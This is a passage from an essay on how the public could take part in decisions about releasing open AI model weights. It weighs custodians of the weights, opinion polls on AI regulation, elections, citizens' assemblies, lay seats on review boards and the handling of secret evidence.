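If this access ran only through the developer's computers, the developer or a government could end it when it mattered most. The American order of June 2026, for example, led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. A country could instead give copies of the weights to several custodians, such as a court, a university and an allied government, each with enough computing power to run them. No single person could then cut off all the custodians.

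Each extra custodian makes a leak more likely. If every custodian has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five custodians and 18% with ten. The country would therefore want only as many custodians as it needs to prevent a monopoly.

Custodians would not satisfy a small business that wants to be free of its supplier, but they would do more to reduce the danger of a coup. That danger depends mainly on whether other institutions can detect an abuse of power and resist it. A few well-equipped institutions would probably do this better than millions of people with a model they could not afford to run. The wish to spread power is therefore a weaker reason for publication than it first appears.

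Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones. This is a good argument against simply keeping models closed, so a government that stops companies from publishing their strongest models should also require them to share access with bodies the government does not control.

### What surveys have found

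Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI but appear to have asked very little about open weights. The clearest result comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the institute in September 2023 and found that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. The institute simplified the question because it thought few people would know what model weights were.

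The remaining 30% took neither side and could have reversed the result. The poll is three years old and does not show how voters would weigh the risk of misuse against the risk of monopoly. According to TIME, the institute advocates a more cautious path in AI development. TIME reported in 2024 that another of the institute's polls suggested voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no figure.

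There is more evidence on who should have authority over AI in general. The polling company Verasight asked about this in April (*91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated*, 2026) and published a second survey in July (Verasight, 2026). *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026) and *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) cover similar topics.

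| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, April 2026 | 2,840 voters | Who should be responsible for AI safety? | Companies 43%, government 28%, an independent third party 26% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? (more than one answer possible) | Technology industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |
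| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should government review before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should government or companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Should the federal government be able to block risky AI releases? | 81% in favour |
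| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Who should have the final say on safety standards? | Government rather than companies, 49% |

The answers seem to conflict partly because the questions differ. Being responsible for safety may mean making a model safe, which only its developer can do well, while having the final say means being able to overrule the developer. Someone could sensibly want companies to be responsible for safety and the government to have the final say. A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults in September also found support for companies and the government sharing responsibility.

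In Verasight's June survey, 81% of respondents would let the government block a model's release, but only 30% trusted it more than developers such as Anthropic to judge accurately whether a model was safe. So at least 51% would give the government this power without trusting its judgment more than the companies'.

Poll questions often omit details that matter for open weights. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes a question about requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for review before release, but its wording does not specify what would happen if a model failed.

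The same survey found that 86% of voters agreed there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Taken literally, that would rule out publishing those systems' weights, because nobody could switch off every copy. But the question left out open models and any drawback of an off switch. Voters might answer very differently if they had to choose between an off switch and freedom from a few large companies.

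A more useful survey would explain in plain words that anyone can run and change an open model and that nobody can withdraw it. It would then ask about specific models, such as one that translates, one that is good at hacking, and one that could help a novice make a virus.

### Elections and legislation

In a democracy, the public usually decides by electing people who pass laws. Senator Bernie Sanders complained in 2026 that the public had had "virtually no input" into AI so far (quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

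In a Data for Progress poll of over 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the Sanders/Casar bill for an AI pause and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The result suggests that strict AI laws could be popular, but it does not show what voters think about publishing models that companies have already trained.

Elections are a weak way to decide a question as specific as when to open an AI model, because each voter gets one vote for a candidate with views on hundreds of subjects. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a group launched by Alex Bores, who had recently lost a race for Congress. Voters of both parties thought the American public should decide AI's future, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. But they ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared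 about, so a politician who ignores their views on open models is unlikely to lose many votes.

The parties also gave voters little to choose between. In a national poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, but few thought either party had an advantage in handling it.

Companies have much more at stake than most voters and can spend accordingly. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported that political groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had already spent more than $55 million on the 2026 races. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about 85% were concerned about such spending. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, helped run the poll.

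Legislation is still a reasonable route, because only a law can force a developer to wait, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. But elections mainly show whether people want more or less control of AI, so someone still has to find out what they would want for open weights in particular.

### Citizens' assemblies and company forums

A citizens' assembly can look at one question in detail. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population in age, education and other respects. The members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question and make recommendations. Seger and colleagues think selection by lot gives an assembly a better claim to speak for the public than an open consultation, because volunteers tend to have strong views or something to gain.

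They say the aim is legitimacy, which they define as acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, whether or not everyone agrees with the result. This aim suits decisions about open weights, because no decision will satisfy both a company that wants to build on a model and a virologist who fears it.

French-speaking Switzerland held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. Its 40 members produced 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers also surveyed 734 residents. The Edinburgh Futures Institute reports that an assembly of people with a professional or other stake in AI has recommended that the United Kingdom set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI.

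An assembly of 40 people can work out good proposals, but it is too small to settle a close vote. If 60% of a population would oppose a release after hearing all the evidence, a random group of 40 would have about a 13% chance of producing a tie or a majority in favour. With 500 people, that chance would be negligible. A government could have a small assembly write the options, then give a larger sample the same information and let it choose among them.

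Companies have organised similar exercises. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. Anthropic's project used public input to write principles for a model's behaviour. In 2026, Stanford University brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss how AI agents should behave (*Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents*, 2026). Meta, Microsoft and four other named companies took part.

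Neither Anthropic's project nor the Stanford forum was about whether to publish model weights. A company that chooses the subject can consult people about how a chatbot should behave while keeping the most consequential decisions for itself. It can also ignore recommendations it does not like. To give a forum real authority over a release, the company would have to let someone else write the question and the briefing, and promise before the forum met to follow the result.

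Commercial pressure makes a company unlikely to make such a promise about its best model. A promise about its general rule for releases is more plausible, especially if several competitors adopt the result together. Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decisions, which would help outsiders tell a real transfer of authority from publicity.

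### Seats on review bodies

Members of the public could also sit on the bodies that review individual models. In a 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 66% of voters wanted AI companies to reserve a board seat for government regulators. A regulator on the board would learn about a risky release early. But the other directors could outvote the regulator, who might also come to sympathise too much with the company.

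Seats for the public on an independent board would be more useful. Seger and colleagues mention proposals for small boards of people with different interests to review the release of high-risk models. If companies, civil society groups and academics choose their own representatives, the public may have nobody on the board. Choosing some members by lot from the general population would help prevent this.

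The lay members should have votes, because a panel of specialists can easily ignore people who may only comment. A law could, for example, require majorities of both the experts and the lay members to approve the release of a model above a danger threshold. The lay members could then stop a release they thought too risky but could not force through one that the experts considered unsafe.

### Expertise and speed

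Parts of a release decision need no technical training, though critics can fairly say that most people know nothing about virology or fine-tuning. Suppose experts estimate a 1% chance that an open model would enable an attack that kills 10,000 people, and a good chance that it would save small businesses a lot of money. An economist or a virologist can improve those estimates, but has no special authority to say whether the risk is worth taking.

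Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that supporters of citizens' assemblies need to ask which questions suit an assembly. For open weights, an assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, who must prove their case when tests are inconclusive, and how much weight to give the danger of monopoly. Experts could then test each model against the assembly's standard.

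Testers would still make value judgements when deciding which attacker to imagine and when to stop looking for new attacks, so they could influence the outcome without appearing to make policy. Lay members of a review panel could ask them to explain those choices, much as jurors hear the reasoning of expert witnesses.

The same division of work also answers most of the objection about speed. The Swiss assembly met in November 2025, and its final report appeared in February 2026. Three months is most of the current lag between closed and open models, so an assembly that met for each model would often report after a rival had published a similar one. If the public sets the standard in advance, a panel can apply it to each model within weeks.

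A standard can go out of date, so a standing assembly could review it every year, and the panel could call a special meeting if a model had abilities that the standard did not cover. The developer would have to keep the model closed until the assembly had met. A delay of a few months would usually be reasonable for a model that is dangerous in a new way.

### Secret evidence

The public cannot always see the evidence a decision depends on. In Verasight's June survey, 89% of respondents wanted AI companies to publish the results of all their internal safety tests. Companies could probably publish most of these results. But a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack would also help someone planning a real one, and intelligence agencies will not tell 40 members of the public which groups they are watching.

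A few lay members could pass security checks, see the secret evidence and tell the others whether the public summary was fair. Everyone else would have to trust them. The checks would also exclude some people, perhaps including those most suspicious of the government, so the members who saw the evidence would be less representative than the rest.

Officials could abuse secrecy to get the decision they want. For example, a government that dislikes a foreign model might claim to have secret proof that the model is dangerous. An independent judge should be able to examine the evidence, and officials should have to publish as much of it as they safely can, including how confident they are. If officials cannot persuade even the cleared lay members, the secret evidence should not count against the model.

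Secrecy is less of a problem when the public sets a general standard. People can decide whether they would accept a 1% chance of a pandemic without knowing how to cause one.

### People abroad who have no vote

A national vote on whether to open a model affects people in every country, but voters abroad would have no say in it. Americans could vote for a release whose victims were mostly in places with weaker hospitals and older computers, or vote to keep a model closed when people elsewhere had no reliable alternative.

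Americans are divided on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In the Fox News poll, 51% wanted it to coordinate and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists a global assembly among its options for public participation in AI governance. A 100-member assembly chosen in proportion to population would have about 4 members from the United States and about 35 from China or India. It would represent the people affected much better than an American election would. But no government would have to obey the assembly, and the countries whose companies can publish dangerous models would be the least willing to give up control.

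Organisers would also struggle to ensure that everyone could speak freely. Seger and colleagues note that some authoritarian governments have accepted this kind of deliberation, but members from those countries might reasonably fear the consequences of criticising official policy.

Several countries could start by holding separate assemblies on the same question, with the same briefing. If assemblies in the United States, India, Brazil and France all opposed publishing models that could help a novice make a pandemic virus, a government that allowed publication could not easily claim that the restriction merely reflected one country's interests. If the assemblies disagreed about models that are good at hacking, negotiators would know not to expect a common rule on those models soon.
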